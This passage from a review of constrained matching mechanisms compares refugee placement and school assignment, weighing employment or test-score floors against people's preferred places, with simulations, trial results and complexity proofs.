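To find out what determines how far a minimum average outcome keeps people from places they prefer, Acharya and colleagues simulated 100 agents and 100 places with one seat each. They varied two correlations, giving nine scenarios. The correlation between an agent's own preferences and her scores, which is positive if she tends to like the places where she would do well, was −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The correlation between different agents' preferences was 0, 0.5 or 0.8. They again cut rankings to ten places.

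The more similar the agents' rankings are, the fewer agents get a place they want, even before the floor has any effect. If all 100 agents have the same ranking, exactly three get a top-three place whatever the planner does, so a floor cannot reduce that number. Strong competition for the same places therefore also limits how much a floor can reduce the number of agents who get a place they want.

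The level at which a minimum average employment rate starts to keep families out of cities they prefer depends on how their preferences correlate with their chances of finding work. If families prefer the cities where they are likely to find work, free choice already produces a high average, and only a high minimum changes where they are placed. Even a low minimum will send some families elsewhere if they prefer cities where they are unlikely to find work.

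When preferences and scores conflict, agents give up more to meet a minimum average score if their tastes differ. Most of them could then get a favourite place, where they score badly, so free choice lowers the average a lot. When everyone wants the same places, few get them, and scores are also similar across agents, so who goes where matters less to the total. If all agents had identical scores, every full assignment would have the same average.

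In the refugee data, the correlation between a family's preferences and its scores averages 0.03, and the correlation between two families' preferences averages 0.67. The closest simulations have a correlation of zero within agents and between 0.5 and 0.8 across them. One would expect the low starting share of 25 percent in that case. One would also expect the 36 percent employment under full rankings, which is close to the 34 percent that the agency achieved without considering rankings. If preferences have almost nothing to do with job prospects, following them should neither help nor harm employment much.

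The scores have a correlation of 0.75 across families, because some cities are better for nearly everyone. Those cities have a fixed number of seats, so the planner can raise the average score only by giving the seats to the families who benefit most from them.

Acharya and colleagues suggest telling families their predicted chances of employment in each city before they rank the cities. If families gave those chances some weight, their rankings would align more closely with their scores, and the floor would bind only at a higher level. But scores are even more alike across families than rankings are. Families who followed them might compete harder for the same cities, and fewer would get a top-three city even when the floor doesn't bind.

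### Who chooses first

The refugee results come from one randomly drawn queue. To see how much the order matters, Acharya and colleagues tried 100 random orders at each floor in four of the nine simulated scenarios. The top-three share differed by 5 to 18 points between the best and worst orders, with a median of 13. That median is larger than the 10-point drop the floor causes in the refugee data, although chance matters more among 100 agents than among 561. The average score varied less, by at most 6 points.

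To keep the mechanism strategy-proof, the planner has to choose the order without looking at the reported rankings. Acharya and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on a random sample of 100 refugee families.

In the first, the planner predicts everyone's preferences, finds the best of 100 orders for the predicted rankings, and uses that order for the real ones. The researchers simulated prediction errors by scrambling the families' rankings to three different degrees. The predicted top three matched the real top three for 77 percent of families in the mildest version, 37 percent in the second, and 3 percent in the third. The planner captured a large part of the possible gain in the mildest version, but the gain depended heavily on how accurate the predictions were. An agency that has never recorded stated preferences would struggle to predict them as accurately as in the mildest version.

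The other method needs no information about preferences. The planner starts with the families whose scores vary least from city to city. This order captured a substantial share of the possible gain, while the reverse order generally did worse than a typical random order.

This order works because families whose chance of work varies little between places use little slack wherever they go. In an interview with the Immigration Policy Lab, the research group that developed the method, Hainmueller imagines a refugee who has a 15 percent chance of work in each of ten places but would be much happier in one of them. The planner can grant that wish without lowering that refugee's chance of work. Suppose the slack is 40 and no two families want the same seat. Placing one family in its favourite city would use all 40, while placing each of four other families in theirs would use 10. If the first family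 is placed first, only that family gets its favourite city, but the other four all get theirs if it is placed last.

Ordering families by variance can disadvantage whole groups, however, because the spread of a family's scores depends on traits such as education and country of origin. Suppose refugees from one country have a 5 to 15 percent chance of finding work, depending on the city, while refugees from another have a 20 to 70 percent chance. Every year, nearly all the families from the first country will then choose before those from the second. In a random queue, every family has the same chance of an early turn.

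Acharya and colleagues see some fairness in the rule, because families with little to gain in employment get more of what they want, and those with much to gain can get better job prospects instead. But they warn that either method may systematically put people of certain backgrounds later in the queue, and suggest that a planner might need to constrain the order further to prevent this.

### Inferring wishes from departures

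The top-three shares depend on rankings that no family gave. A departure shows that a refugee preferred to leave one city, but the records don't show how she would have ranked the other thirty-nine. Staying is also ambiguous, because some people probably stay in cities they dislike to avoid the expense of moving or the loss of support that may follow if they leave the area within 90 days of placement.

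The method also uses a short list of traits to predict departures, so two families with the same traits get the same ranking of cities, even if one of them has a close friend in Denver. This probably makes the rankings more alike than the families' real preferences. If so, the true correlation across families is below 0.67, and more than 25 percent of families could have been placed in one of their top three cities.

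The correlation of 0.03 is also a little suspicious. Acharya and colleagues cite evidence that refugees in the United States mostly relocate to look for work or to join people from their own country. Cities where newcomers find jobs quickly should then lose fewer of them, and the correlation should be clearly positive. Perhaps having a job within 90 days matters little to the decision, or perhaps both sets of predictions are too noisy to show the connection. If the predictions are too noisy, the floor may keep fewer families out of their preferred cities than the figures indicate.

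Acharya and colleagues tried to correct for the cost of moving. They built another model that predicts whether refugees will leave a city from its unemployment, income, rents, welfare spending and share of residents from the refugee's own country. They then ranked the cities by how far a family's predicted chance of leaving fell below the chance predicted from these local conditions. Their reasoning was that a family that seems likely to stay where most people would leave must really like the place.

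With these adjusted rankings, the curve has a similar shape, but the top-three share is lower at every floor, at roughly 5 to 15 percent, because more families favour the same cities and fewer can have one. The general pattern holds, but the 25 and 15 percent figures do not. The correction may also remove part of the families' preferences from the rankings, because it treats a large community from their own country as a cost of moving, when such a community is a reason to like a city.

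Data on refugees' stated preferences would settle much of this, but they remain scarce. Acharya and colleagues knew of no systematic data in any country, though the Dutch government had begun to record refugees' wishes in interviews. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Why Matching Matters*, most government-led programmes still place people by short-term criteria and capacity rather than by their skills or preferences. *Priority Blockers* (2026) uses records of 329 families from HIAS, another American resettlement agency, but has to simulate their preferences.

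RUTH is a newer source of real preferences. It matches Ukrainian refugees with American sponsors, using the refugees' relocation preferences and the sponsors' priorities (Trapp 2023). But these refugees needed a sponsor to enter the country, and their preferences may differ from those of families whom an agency places in one of forty cities. How much families know about the cities they would be ranking is also an open question, as Bansak says in the Immigration Policy Lab interview.

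### Predicted jobs and real jobs

The employment figures have a different weakness. The 34 percent is the share of people who had jobs, whereas the 41 and 52 percent are predictions from the same models that guided the assignment. Choosing cities by their predicted employment tends to favour overestimates, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a family's true chance of work is 30 percent in every city, but the model's estimates range from 20 to 40 percent. A planner who maximises predicted employment picks a city with an estimate of 40 percent and reports that figure, although the family's true chance is still 30 percent.

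Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested how large the effect could be in this setting in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated refugees with traits like those in the American data and made each person's chance of work the average of a personal part and a city part. If every city is full, moving people around cannot change total expected employment, because the sum always contains the same personal and city parts. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and assigned 1,000 others. With the kind of model that Acharya and colleagues use, the predicted gain was still around 60 percent.

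A rise from 34 to 52 percent is a relative gain of 53 percent, so an error could in principle account for all of it. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that a model's own predictions are poor evidence that the assignments work, though they stress that it doesn't prove the real assignments are ineffective.

The error should have little effect on the 36 percent, because the scores play no part in the assignment when families choose freely from full rankings. At the highest floor, the assignment depends entirely on the scores. Any exaggeration therefore makes the gain from a floor look larger than it is, without changing the loss of preferred cities.

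Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied with estimates based on the outcomes of real refugees. Some had, by chance, gone to the city the algorithm would have picked. Inverse probability weighting uses only these people and gives more weight to those who were less likely to end up there. If a city received 2 percent of refugees, each person included from that city counts fifty times. This avoids the winner's curse but makes the estimate imprecise. Two further methods start from the model's predictions and use the same people to correct its errors.

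The table shows the estimated gain in percentage points when the planner maximises employment and ignores preferences. Estimates for the first period, from the last quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2016, use the original models. Estimates for the second period, which covers all of 2016, use newer models. The figures are for individuals, so they are not directly comparable with the family averages above.

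| Method | Gain, first period | 95% interval | Gain, all of 2016 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 13.2 | – | 8.4 | – |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Predictions with correction | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 to 17.0 |
| Predictions with correction, local weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 to 14.8 |

The estimates are mostly close to the model's own, so at least some of the gain is probably real. But several intervals include zero, and the only method that doesn't use predictions gives a gain of just 4.3 points for 2016. Even a moderate overestimate would change the tradeoff between employment and preferred cities. If the real gain were 9.6 points where the model predicts 13.2, and the same proportion held for the 561 families, the 11 points of employment between the lowest and highest floors would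 shrink to 8. Each real point of employment would then mean losing 1.25 points of top-three share instead of 0.9.

The best evidence that predicted employment gains can be achieved in practice comes from Switzerland. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report on about 2,000 refugee cases. The Swiss authorities randomly gave each case a recommendation either for the canton the algorithm chose or for a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Over three years, refugees in the random-canton group were employed 22.3 percent of the time, and those in the algorithm group 2.2 percentage points more (95 percent interval 0.05 to 4.33). For people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points.

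These are relative gains of 10 and 17 percent, far below the 53 percent predicted for the United States. But the Swiss algorithm worked under tighter conditions, with no data on education or language skills and strict quotas that limited its choices. Employment in the two groups was similar through the first year and diverged only later, so a count after 90 days would have missed the benefit.

The trial didn't take refugees' wishes into account, and legal restrictions make it hard to change canton. Only 5.4 percent of the control group did so within three years. Refugees in the United States can move more freely, and Bansak argues in the interview that people sent where they don't want to be will probably leave. In the American data, a city ranks low for a family if the family is relatively likely to leave it, so some of the predicted job gains from a high employment floor may disappear when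 families move.

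## Kindergarten pupils in Tennessee: test scores against preferred schools

Acharya and colleagues also tried the constrained priority mechanism on schools, requiring a minimum average test score. A school district might want such a minimum if it doubts that parents choose the schools that teach their children best. The pupils lost far more of their preferred places than the refugee families did, for a gain of about the same size.

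### The pupils, the scores and the rankings

The data come from Project STAR, a class-size experiment that began in Tennessee in 1985 and followed a cohort from kindergarten to third grade. Acharya and colleagues found 1,674 children at 33 schools with complete records for all four grades, and drew 1,000 of them at random. Each school's capacity was its actual enrolment, as in the refugee test.

The outcome score is a child's predicted total for reading, maths and listening on the Stanford Achievement Test at the end of kindergarten. The researchers calculated it for every child at every school from the child's age, sex, race, and eligibility for free lunches and special education.

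The researchers inferred the rankings from later transfers, much as they had used the refugees' departures. They gave a child 3 points for leaving the school after kindergarten, 2 for leaving after first grade, 1 for leaving after second grade and 0 for staying. They then ranked the schools for each child from the fewest predicted points to the most, again keeping only the top ten.

| Assignment | Average test score | Pupils in one of their top three schools |
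|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | about 1490 (observed) | – |
| Choosing in turn, floor too low to matter | 1502 (predicted) | about 42%, or 420 pupils |
| Choosing in turn, highest feasible floor | 1519 (predicted) | about 10%, or 100 pupils |

The lowest and highest floors are 17 points apart, about a fifth of the observed scores' standard deviation of 86. Moving from the lowest floor to the highest removes three quarters of the original 420 pupils from top-three schools, a net fall of 320, or about 19 pupils for each point on the test.

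For the refugees, the 11-point rise in employment was also about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they lost only 40 percent of their top-three places. Acharya and colleagues warn that the shares in the two tests cannot be compared directly, because the numbers of people, places and seats differ. Still, 10 percent is very low. If the 33 schools were the same size, any three would hold 9 percent of the seats, so a lottery that ignored preferences would do almost as well.

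### Why the cost is steep

The average correlation between a pupil's preferences and scores is 0.11, compared with 0.03 for the refugees. With a stronger correlation, fewer pupils should have to give up a preferred school to meet a minimum average score, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in a pupil's scores across schools.

Acharya and colleagues attribute the steep loss of preferred places to competition for the same schools. The average correlation between two pupils' rankings is 0.93, compared with 0.67 for refugee families. If the planner refuses a pupil one popular school to keep the average test score up, the others she would like are probably full too.

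This can't be the whole explanation, because if all pupils ranked the schools identically, a floor could not change the top-three share. With 33 schools and a correlation of 0.93, two pupils can still rank the same school three or four positions apart, so they may agree on which ten schools are good but not on which three are best. Pupils who choose freely can sort themselves by these small differences, which a planner who assigns by score mostly ignores. If so, the fall from 42 to 10 percent may exaggerate the harm, because many pupils would drop only from, say, third choice to sixth. The average rank would show whether this is true, but Acharya and colleagues report only the top-three share.

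The rankings are unreliable. The transfer measure has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which imply that only 2 to 4 percent of the children changed schools. That is one or two per school, too few for a model to learn which kinds of children like each school. The model will probably make similar predictions for everyone at a given school, so the rankings will look alike even if parents' preferences differ. Some of the transfers may also have happened because a family moved house.

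The test scores rest on slightly better evidence, but each school had only about 50 children. Because the sample was so small, the researchers used the same data to train and validate the models. The winner's curse is therefore a concern here too, and the real gain from a high minimum average score is probably less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Whether parents choose effective schools

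The case for a floor on scores is strongest if parents overlook something the planner can measure. Harris and Larsen (2019) note that four earlier studies all found that parents prefer schools close to home with high test scores. But a school can have high scores because it enrols able children, not because it is effective at improving their results.

Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, separated the two using data on more than 250,000 applicants to New York City's high schools. Applicants rank up to 12 programmes, and the city assigns them by deferred acceptance. Most list fewer than 12, so they have no reason to misreport their preferences. The researchers estimated each school's effect on test scores, graduation and college attendance, using the lists to correct for differences between pupils who choose different schools.

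Effective schools were more popular, but they also enrolled abler pupils. Among schools with similar pupils, parents did not favour the more effective ones or those that were unusually good for their own child. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues point out that parents could still be choosing rationally. They may value able classmates for their own sake, or treat them as a sign of good teaching when teaching quality is hard to judge. At the time, the city's school reports listed exam results but not how much pupils had improved.

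Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?*, found that parents in Trinidad and Tobago prefer schools that raise scores on important exams, even among schools with similar pupils. They also prefer schools that reduce arrests and teenage motherhood, and these effects matter relatively more to parents whose children have low marks. This suggests that some parents look for what their own child needs.

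The same study gives a reason to be wary of requiring a minimum average test score, even where parents choose schools badly. A school's effect on exam results was only weakly related to its effects on arrests, dropout, teenage motherhood and formal employment. A planner who looks only at scores could therefore move a child from a school that lowers her risk of arrest to one that is better at teaching maths.

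### Raising match quality without overriding priorities

The New York findings led Abdulkadiroglu, Dur and Grigoryan to ask, in *School Assignment by Match Quality* (2021), whether a district could improve results even if parents ignore effectiveness. Their match quality plays the same role as an outcome score. They look for the stable assignment with the highest total match quality, rather than imposing a floor. An assignment is stable if nobody has justified envy or prefers a school with an empty seat to their own.

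The planner has some freedom because districts usually sort pupils into a few broad priority classes, such as those who have a sibling at the school or live nearby. Normally a lottery decides between pupils in the same class. Suppose pupils 1 and 2 both prefer school X to school Y and have equal priority for the last seat at X. Whoever doesn't get it goes to Y. Pupil 1's match quality is 0.9 at X and 0.5 at Y, while pupil 2's is 0.6 at X and 0.8 at Y. Total match quality is 1.7 if pupil 1 gets the seat and 1.1 if pupil 2 does. Both assignments are stable, so the planner can skip the lottery and give the seat to pupil 1.

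Finding the best stable assignment for a whole district is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues split the problem up by cutoffs, where a school's cutoff is the lowest priority class it admits.

1. Fix a cutoff for every school.
2. For each pupil, list the schools whose cutoff she meets. Remove any school if she prefers another one where her priority is strictly better than the cutoff.
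3. Assign every pupil to a school on her list so that total match quality is as high as possible. This is a network-flow problem, which computers can solve quickly.
4. Repeat for other sets of cutoffs and keep the best result.

With 20 schools and four priority classes, there are about 1.1 trillion sets of cutoffs. The researchers therefore begin with two algorithms that rule out many of the cutoffs no stable assignment could have. For large districts, they run deferred acceptance with a lottery and solve the problem only for the resulting cutoffs.

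The simulations used 1,000 pupils and 20 schools with 50 seats each, under 75 combinations of assumptions about what pupils want. On average, total match quality was about 40 percent higher than under deferred acceptance with a lottery. The shortcut for large districts did almost as well. Ordinary deferred acceptance with ties broken by match quality instead of a lottery gave less than two thirds of the gain.

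The 40 percent increase depends heavily on invented numbers. The researchers drew each match quality at random between 0 and 1, independently of the pupils' preferences. A lottery then gives an average of about 0.5, and the best stable assignment raises it to about 0.7. The value of that increase depends on how much the match between pupil and school matters in real life.

The method can also produce assignments that are not Pareto efficient. Suppose pupil 1 prefers school X and pupil 2 prefers school Y, and they have equal priority at both. If each would learn more at the other's favourite, the planner sends both to their second choice. This assignment counts as stable because neither pupil has higher priority than the other, but both would like to swap. Under the constrained priority mechanism, they would get their favourites unless that pushed the average below the floor.

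Pupil 1 can also gain by falsely listing only X, because the only stable assignment then gives both pupils their favourite school. The simulations measure match quality but not pupils' ranks, so they don't show how often families would lose a school they prefer.

### An achievement-maximising planner in New York

A more recent study of New York's high schools estimates how much match matters in practice. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026), in *Who Gets What in Education*, estimated the effects of 294 schools from the records of about 223,000 pupils. They then simulated new assignments for 61,879 pupils from one year. They divide the result of pupil i at school j into three parts:

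Yᵢⱼ = Aᵢ + Qⱼ + Mᵢⱼ

Aᵢ is the pupil's general ability, Qⱼ is the school's average effect on all pupils, and Mᵢⱼ is the extra effect of that school on that pupil. Reassigning pupils cannot change the total of A. If each school keeps the same number of pupils, reassignment cannot change the total of Q either, because a pupil can gain a seat at a good school only if another pupil gives one up. Only the total of M can rise. Among the pupils' actual schools, the variance of Q is more than ten times that of M.

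The table shows predicted maths gains in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Average rank refers to families' original preferences among 849 programmes. Families list at most 12, so the three averages above 100 come from a model of their choices.

| Scenario | Gain in maths | Average rank | Pupils who keep their school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | – | 2.66 | 100% |
| Families rank schools by effectiveness | 0.04 | 352 | 12% |
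| Schools rank pupils by effectiveness | 0.05 | 2.96 | 30% |
| Both | 0.07 | 337 | 1% |
| Planner maximises achievement | 0.09 | 117 | 1% |

The planner also raises graduation and college attendance by 3.8 percentage points each when maximising those outcomes instead. But the maths gain of 0.09 standard deviations is small given that only 3 percent of pupils would attend a school on their original list. It is also about a quarter of the Tennessee gain over actual enrolment, which is 29 points, or 0.34 standard deviations. The Tennessee gain may be larger because younger children respond more to a good match. It may also be overstated, since the New York researchers had about 15 times as many pupils per school and pulled noisy estimates towards the average, which limits the winner's curse. The New York gain may in turn be understated, because the models only allow for match by earlier maths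 results, race, sex and the family's own preferences, and may miss other kinds.

The simulated 40 percent gain, from 0.5 to 0.7, is about 0.7 standard deviations of the invented match quality. In New York, the estimated match effects have a standard deviation of 0.075, so a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in match effects would raise maths scores by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Acharya and colleagues suggested giving refugees information about their prospects, and parents could be given similar information. If a single New York pupil switched from her first choice to the most effective available school, she would gain 0.56 standard deviations on average. If every family ranked schools by effectiveness, the average gain would be only 0.04, because they would all compete for the same seats.

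When schools rank pupils by effectiveness and families keep their own lists, test scores can rise by more than half of the maximum gain with hardly any loss in average rank. A moderate floor on average scores might therefore have little effect on how highly families rank their assigned schools, while a floor near the maximum would deprive almost everyone of a school they chose. But this scenario replaces the schools' existing admission criteria, and the new rankings might not survive a legal challenge because they use race and sex.

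Under the planner's assignment, pupils in the bottom quarter in maths would gain 0.18 standard deviations and the rest 0.06, because the best schools are especially good for low achievers. In the refugee example from Freund and colleagues, by contrast, the highest average put the weaker group in the worse location. Most of the bottom quarter's gain comes from moving stronger pupils out of the best schools. If the planner could only rearrange the bottom quarter among the seats they already had, they would gain 0.04. The planner's full assignment would also increase segregation, raising the share of pupils at schools that are at least 90 percent Black or Hispanic from 46 to 75 percent.

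### More seats at the best schools

If schools differ mainly in overall quality, a district may do better by changing the number of seats at each school. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues simulated closing the least effective schools and moving their seats to an equal number of the most effective ones. Closing 39 schools, or 13 percent, would raise maths scores as much as the achievement-maximising planner does. About 65 percent of pupils would keep their school, compared with 1 percent under the planner. Closing 21 schools would produce a gain of 0.04 and leave the average rank almost the same, at 2.65.

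These figures assume that good schools can expand without getting worse. If the district spread the seats over all the remaining schools instead, it would have to close 76 to match the planner. All the simulations also assume that a school's effect doesn't depend on who attends it, but this is a much bigger assumption when 99 percent of pupils change schools than when 35 percent do.

Closures on this scale are realistic, since New York closed 42 of the 294 schools between 2008 and 2017. The researchers estimate that moving those seats to the most effective schools would have raised maths scores by 0.08 standard deviations. But many families had ranked the closed schools highly, so closures can also deprive people of places they prefer.

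## Refugee placement in Swiss cantons: a strategy-proof rule against one that gives better ranks

Switzerland divides refugees among its 26 cantons by fixed quotas, and around 2019 officials still placed families at random within them. Olberg and Seuken (2022), in *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement*, proposed two rules that would follow families' wishes without giving up much of the employment that a matching algorithm could add. One is a queue in which nobody can gain by lying. The other looks for the acceptable matching that places families highest in their own rankings of cantons, but families can sometimes gain by misreporting those rankings. They did this work in early 2019, independently of Acharya and colleagues, and stopped that autumn because the other paper was further along. Their comparison gives an idea of how much worse families'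 placements are under a strategy-proof rule when the planner also requires a minimum average outcome.

### A floor set as a share of the best

The planner first finds z*, the highest total score of any feasible matching. She then chooses a share α between 0 and 1 and accepts only matchings with a total of at least αz*. With n families, this is the same as requiring an average of at least αz*/n, and at least one feasible matching always meets it. In the three-agent example, z* is 190. If α is 0.75, the total must be at least 142.5, which leaves the same three matchings as a minimum average of 50. If α is 0.9, only 1B-2C-3A is left.

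The first rule, the constrained random serial dictatorship, is the constrained priority mechanism with a randomly drawn queue, so it is strategy-proof.

Noda (2019), in *A Planner-Optimal Matching Mechanism and Its Incentive Compatibility in a Restricted Domain*, uses the same name for a rule that is not strategy-proof. Under that rule, agents may declare places unacceptable. Among the assignments that respect these vetoes, the planner keeps those that do best on her own objective, such as the number of people placed. Agents then choose among the remaining assignments in random order. Suppose places A and B have one seat each, and two agents prefer A but would accept B. If agent 1 falsely declares B unacceptable, the planner can place both agents only by giving A to agent 1. Refugee families in Switzerland cannot veto cantons, because every family has to go to one.

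### Choosing the matching with the best ranks

The second rule, the constrained rank value mechanism, replaces the queue with values that the planner sets for a first choice, a second choice and so on. The planner then picks the acceptable matching with the highest total value. Featherstone (2011) analysed this kind of rule without a floor in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency and a new (but familiar) class*.

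Let v(k) be the value of a kth choice, rᵢ(j) the position of canton j in family i's ranking, gᵢ(j) the family's score there, and qⱼ the number of families that canton j must take. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if family i goes to canton j and 0 if it doesn't. The planner solves this integer program:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ v(rᵢ(j)) · xᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every family i,
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every canton j,
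- Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ(j) · xᵢⱼ ≥ αz*,
- xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1.

If v falls by the same amount from each rank to the next, the rule minimises the average rank. Olberg and Seuken also mention v(k) = 1/k, which makes a first choice worth twice as much as a second, but a tenth worth only slightly more than an eleventh.

When the values fall strictly, every solution is constrained efficient. If an acceptable matching dominated the solution, every family would have at least as good a rank and some family would have a better one, so the total value would be higher. But the planner already picked the acceptable matching with the highest total. The argument fails if two ranks have the same value. A planner who counts only top-three places is indifferent between all the matchings in the three-agent example, so at a floor of 50 she might pick 1B-2C-3A, which 1A-2C-3B dominates.

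The rule can also choose matchings that no queue produces. In the earlier example with two agents and a floor of 0.45, either queue gives one agent their first choice and the other their last, while the compromise 1B-2C gives both their second. The result depends on how much the planner values a second choice. If first, second and last choices are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the compromise totals 1.6 and each queue's matching totals 1, so the planner picks the compromise. If a second choice is worth 0.5, all three matchings tie, and if it is worth 0.3, the compromise totals less than the other two.

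A queue can also produce some constrained efficient matchings that this rule cannot. At a floor of 50 in the three-agent example, 1A-2C-3B gives one first, one second and one third choice, while 1C-2B-3A gives one first choice and two third choices. As long as the planner assigns strictly lower values to lower ranks, the rule picks the first matching, and agent 2 gets their last choice. A random queue gives agent 2 their first choice one time in three.

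Featherstone calls the property this rule achieves rank efficiency. A matching is rank efficient if no other permitted matching gives at least as many agents one of their top k choices for every k, and more agents for some k. This is stricter than Pareto efficiency, as Featherstone shows with an example that has five agents, five places with one seat each, and no floor.

| Place | Agents who rank it first | Agents who rank it second |
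|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | none | 1 and 5 |

If the agents choose in numerical order, agent 1 takes A and everyone else gets their second choice. If agent 1 goes last, the other four get their first choice and agent 1 gets E. Both matchings are Pareto efficient, but only the second is rank efficient. A planner who prefers the second has to accept that four people's gain outweighs one person's loss.

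### Why the floor makes the problem hard

Without a floor, the planner can find the highest total value as quickly as the highest total score, because both are linear assignment problems. With the floor, she has to track both totals at once, and Olberg and Seuken prove that the problem is then NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem.

In the knapsack problem, there are n items, and item i has value wᵢ and size aᵢ. The aim is to pack the most valuable selection whose total size is at most b. Let M be the total size of all the items, and suppose b is less than M, since otherwise everything fits. For each item i, create two families, Fᵢ and Hᵢ, and two cantons with one seat each, Kᵢ and Lᵢ.

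- Both families score M in either of these two cantons and 0 everywhere else, except that Fᵢ scores M + aᵢ in Lᵢ.
- Fᵢ prefers Kᵢ and Hᵢ prefers Lᵢ. The planner sets the rank values so that granting each of these wishes is worth wᵢ/2, and the reverse placement is worth nothing.
- The total score must be at least 2nM + M − b.

The highest possible total is 2nM + M, with every Fᵢ in Lᵢ. Sending a family outside its own two cantons would bring the total down to 2nM or less, which is below the floor. The planner can therefore only decide, for each pair, whether to grant both wishes or neither. Granting them adds wᵢ to the total value and takes aᵢ off the total score, and the floor allows her to lose at most b. The pairs whose wishes she should grant correspond exactly to the items in the best-packed knapsack. (The printed proof leaves out the score of Hᵢ in Kᵢ, but it has to be M.)

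A fast method for every problem of this kind would also solve every knapsack problem, and nobody knows a fast method for that. But the proof relies on choosing rank values to match the knapsack items. When the planner minimises the average rank, each step down counts the same, and ranks are whole numbers no larger than the number of cantons. Knapsack problems with such small values are easy to solve, so this proof doesn't show that finding the best average rank under a floor is NP-hard.

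Olberg and Seuken could run both rules on a laptop at the size they tested. Realistic details could also slow down the queue. For example, if quotas count people instead of families, the floor test is no longer a simple assignment problem and becomes NP-hard too.

### The simulated cost of strategy-proofness

Olberg and Seuken compared the rules on 20 simulated instances, each with 100 families and 26 cantons. They drew each family's score in each canton at random between 0 and an upper limit, and ranked the cantons for each family by a randomly drawn appeal. The table gives the upper limits for score and appeal, in that order.

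| Families | 1 very large canton | 9 large cantons | 6 other large cantons | 10 small cantons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 |

So families tend to like the cantons where they would find work. When α is 1, both rules produce the matching with the highest predicted employment. The next table shows what changes when the planner accepts 10 percent less predicted employment.

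| | Random queue | Rank values |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in average rank | almost 2 places | almost 5 places |
| First choices, full rankings | about 2.4 times as many | about 4.3 times as many |
| First choices, short lists | from 7.9 to 27.2 families | from 7.9 to 41.1 families |

With full rankings, the strategy-proof rule places families about three ranks further down their lists than the rank value rule does. Olberg and Seuken also tested short lists by cutting each family's ranking off after a random number of cantons. If the queue could not give a family a canton on its list, the planner placed that family by score. With these short lists, about 14 fewer families in every 100 get their first choice under the strategy-proof rule than under the rank value rule.

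Short lists also make the average rank misleading, because it covers only the families who get a canton on their list. When Olberg and Seuken lowered α to between 0.7 and 0.5, the average rank got slightly worse, even though more families got a listed canton.

The gap between the two rules has two causes, which the simulations don't separate. Under a floor, the best matching may be one that no queue can produce. A strategy-proof planner must also fix the order without looking at the rankings, so she will usually miss the best order even if there is a good one. Caragiannis and Rathi showed that without a floor, some queue always reaches the matching with the highest total value, so only the second cause remains. Comparing the rank value rule with the best of many queues at the same α would show how much each cause contributes.

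Letting people choose in a random order can, by itself, make the average rank much worse. *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets* (Nikzad, 2022) studies agents who rank places independently and at random, with as many seats as agents. With one seat per place, the best possible average rank was about 1.83 in simulations with up to 10,000 agents. Under a random queue, the average rank grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, reaching about 9 for 10,000. Real preferences overlap more, which makes the gap smaller. Featherstone used the rankings of 900 Harvard business students choosing among 11 countries for a project abroad. Compared with a random queue, a rank value rule would have given about 120 more of them their first or second choice, an increase of over 15 percent.

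Olberg and Seuken also ran a version in which preferences and job prospects mostly conflicted. The ten small cantons, which families like least, offered most families the best chance of work. Giving up a little employment still improved families' ranks considerably under both rules, with full rankings and with short lists. One reason may be that about 23 of the 100 families must go to the small cantons under the quotas in any case, so the planner only decides which ones.

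### What invented data can show

The simulations show that a small reduction in predicted employment can improve ranks a great deal, and that the size of the improvement depends on the rule. They can't show how large it would be in Switzerland, because several assumptions make it easy to grant families' wishes without losing much employment. In the main version, 40 of the 100 families have a score of at most 0.1 in every canton. Moving one of them can therefore lower the expected number of jobs by at most 0.1, so the planner can follow their wishes with almost no loss. The other scores are drawn independently within each group of cantons, so a family that can't have the canton where its score is highest often has another where it is nearly as high. In the American refugee data, by contrast, scores were strongly correlated across families, who therefore compete for the same good places.

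Giving up a tenth of the best result still leaves most of the employment that the algorithm adds. By a rough calculation from the ranges in the table, about 11 of the 100 invented families would find work under random placement, and more than twice as many under the best matching. For the real system, Olberg and Seuken started from an estimate that the algorithm could raise refugee employment in Switzerland by about 73 percent. Giving up 10 percent of the best result would still leave an increase of 56 percent.

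The Swiss trial by Bansak and colleagues measured a much smaller gain, from 22.3 to 24.5 percent of months in employment. If actual employment fell by a tenth, in line with the predictions, it would drop from 24.5 to about 22 percent, and the whole gain would be lost. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, about a third of the gain would remain. A planner could instead set the floor as a share of the improvement over random placement, so that α directly determines how much of that improvement she keeps.

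### Whether families could exploit the better rule

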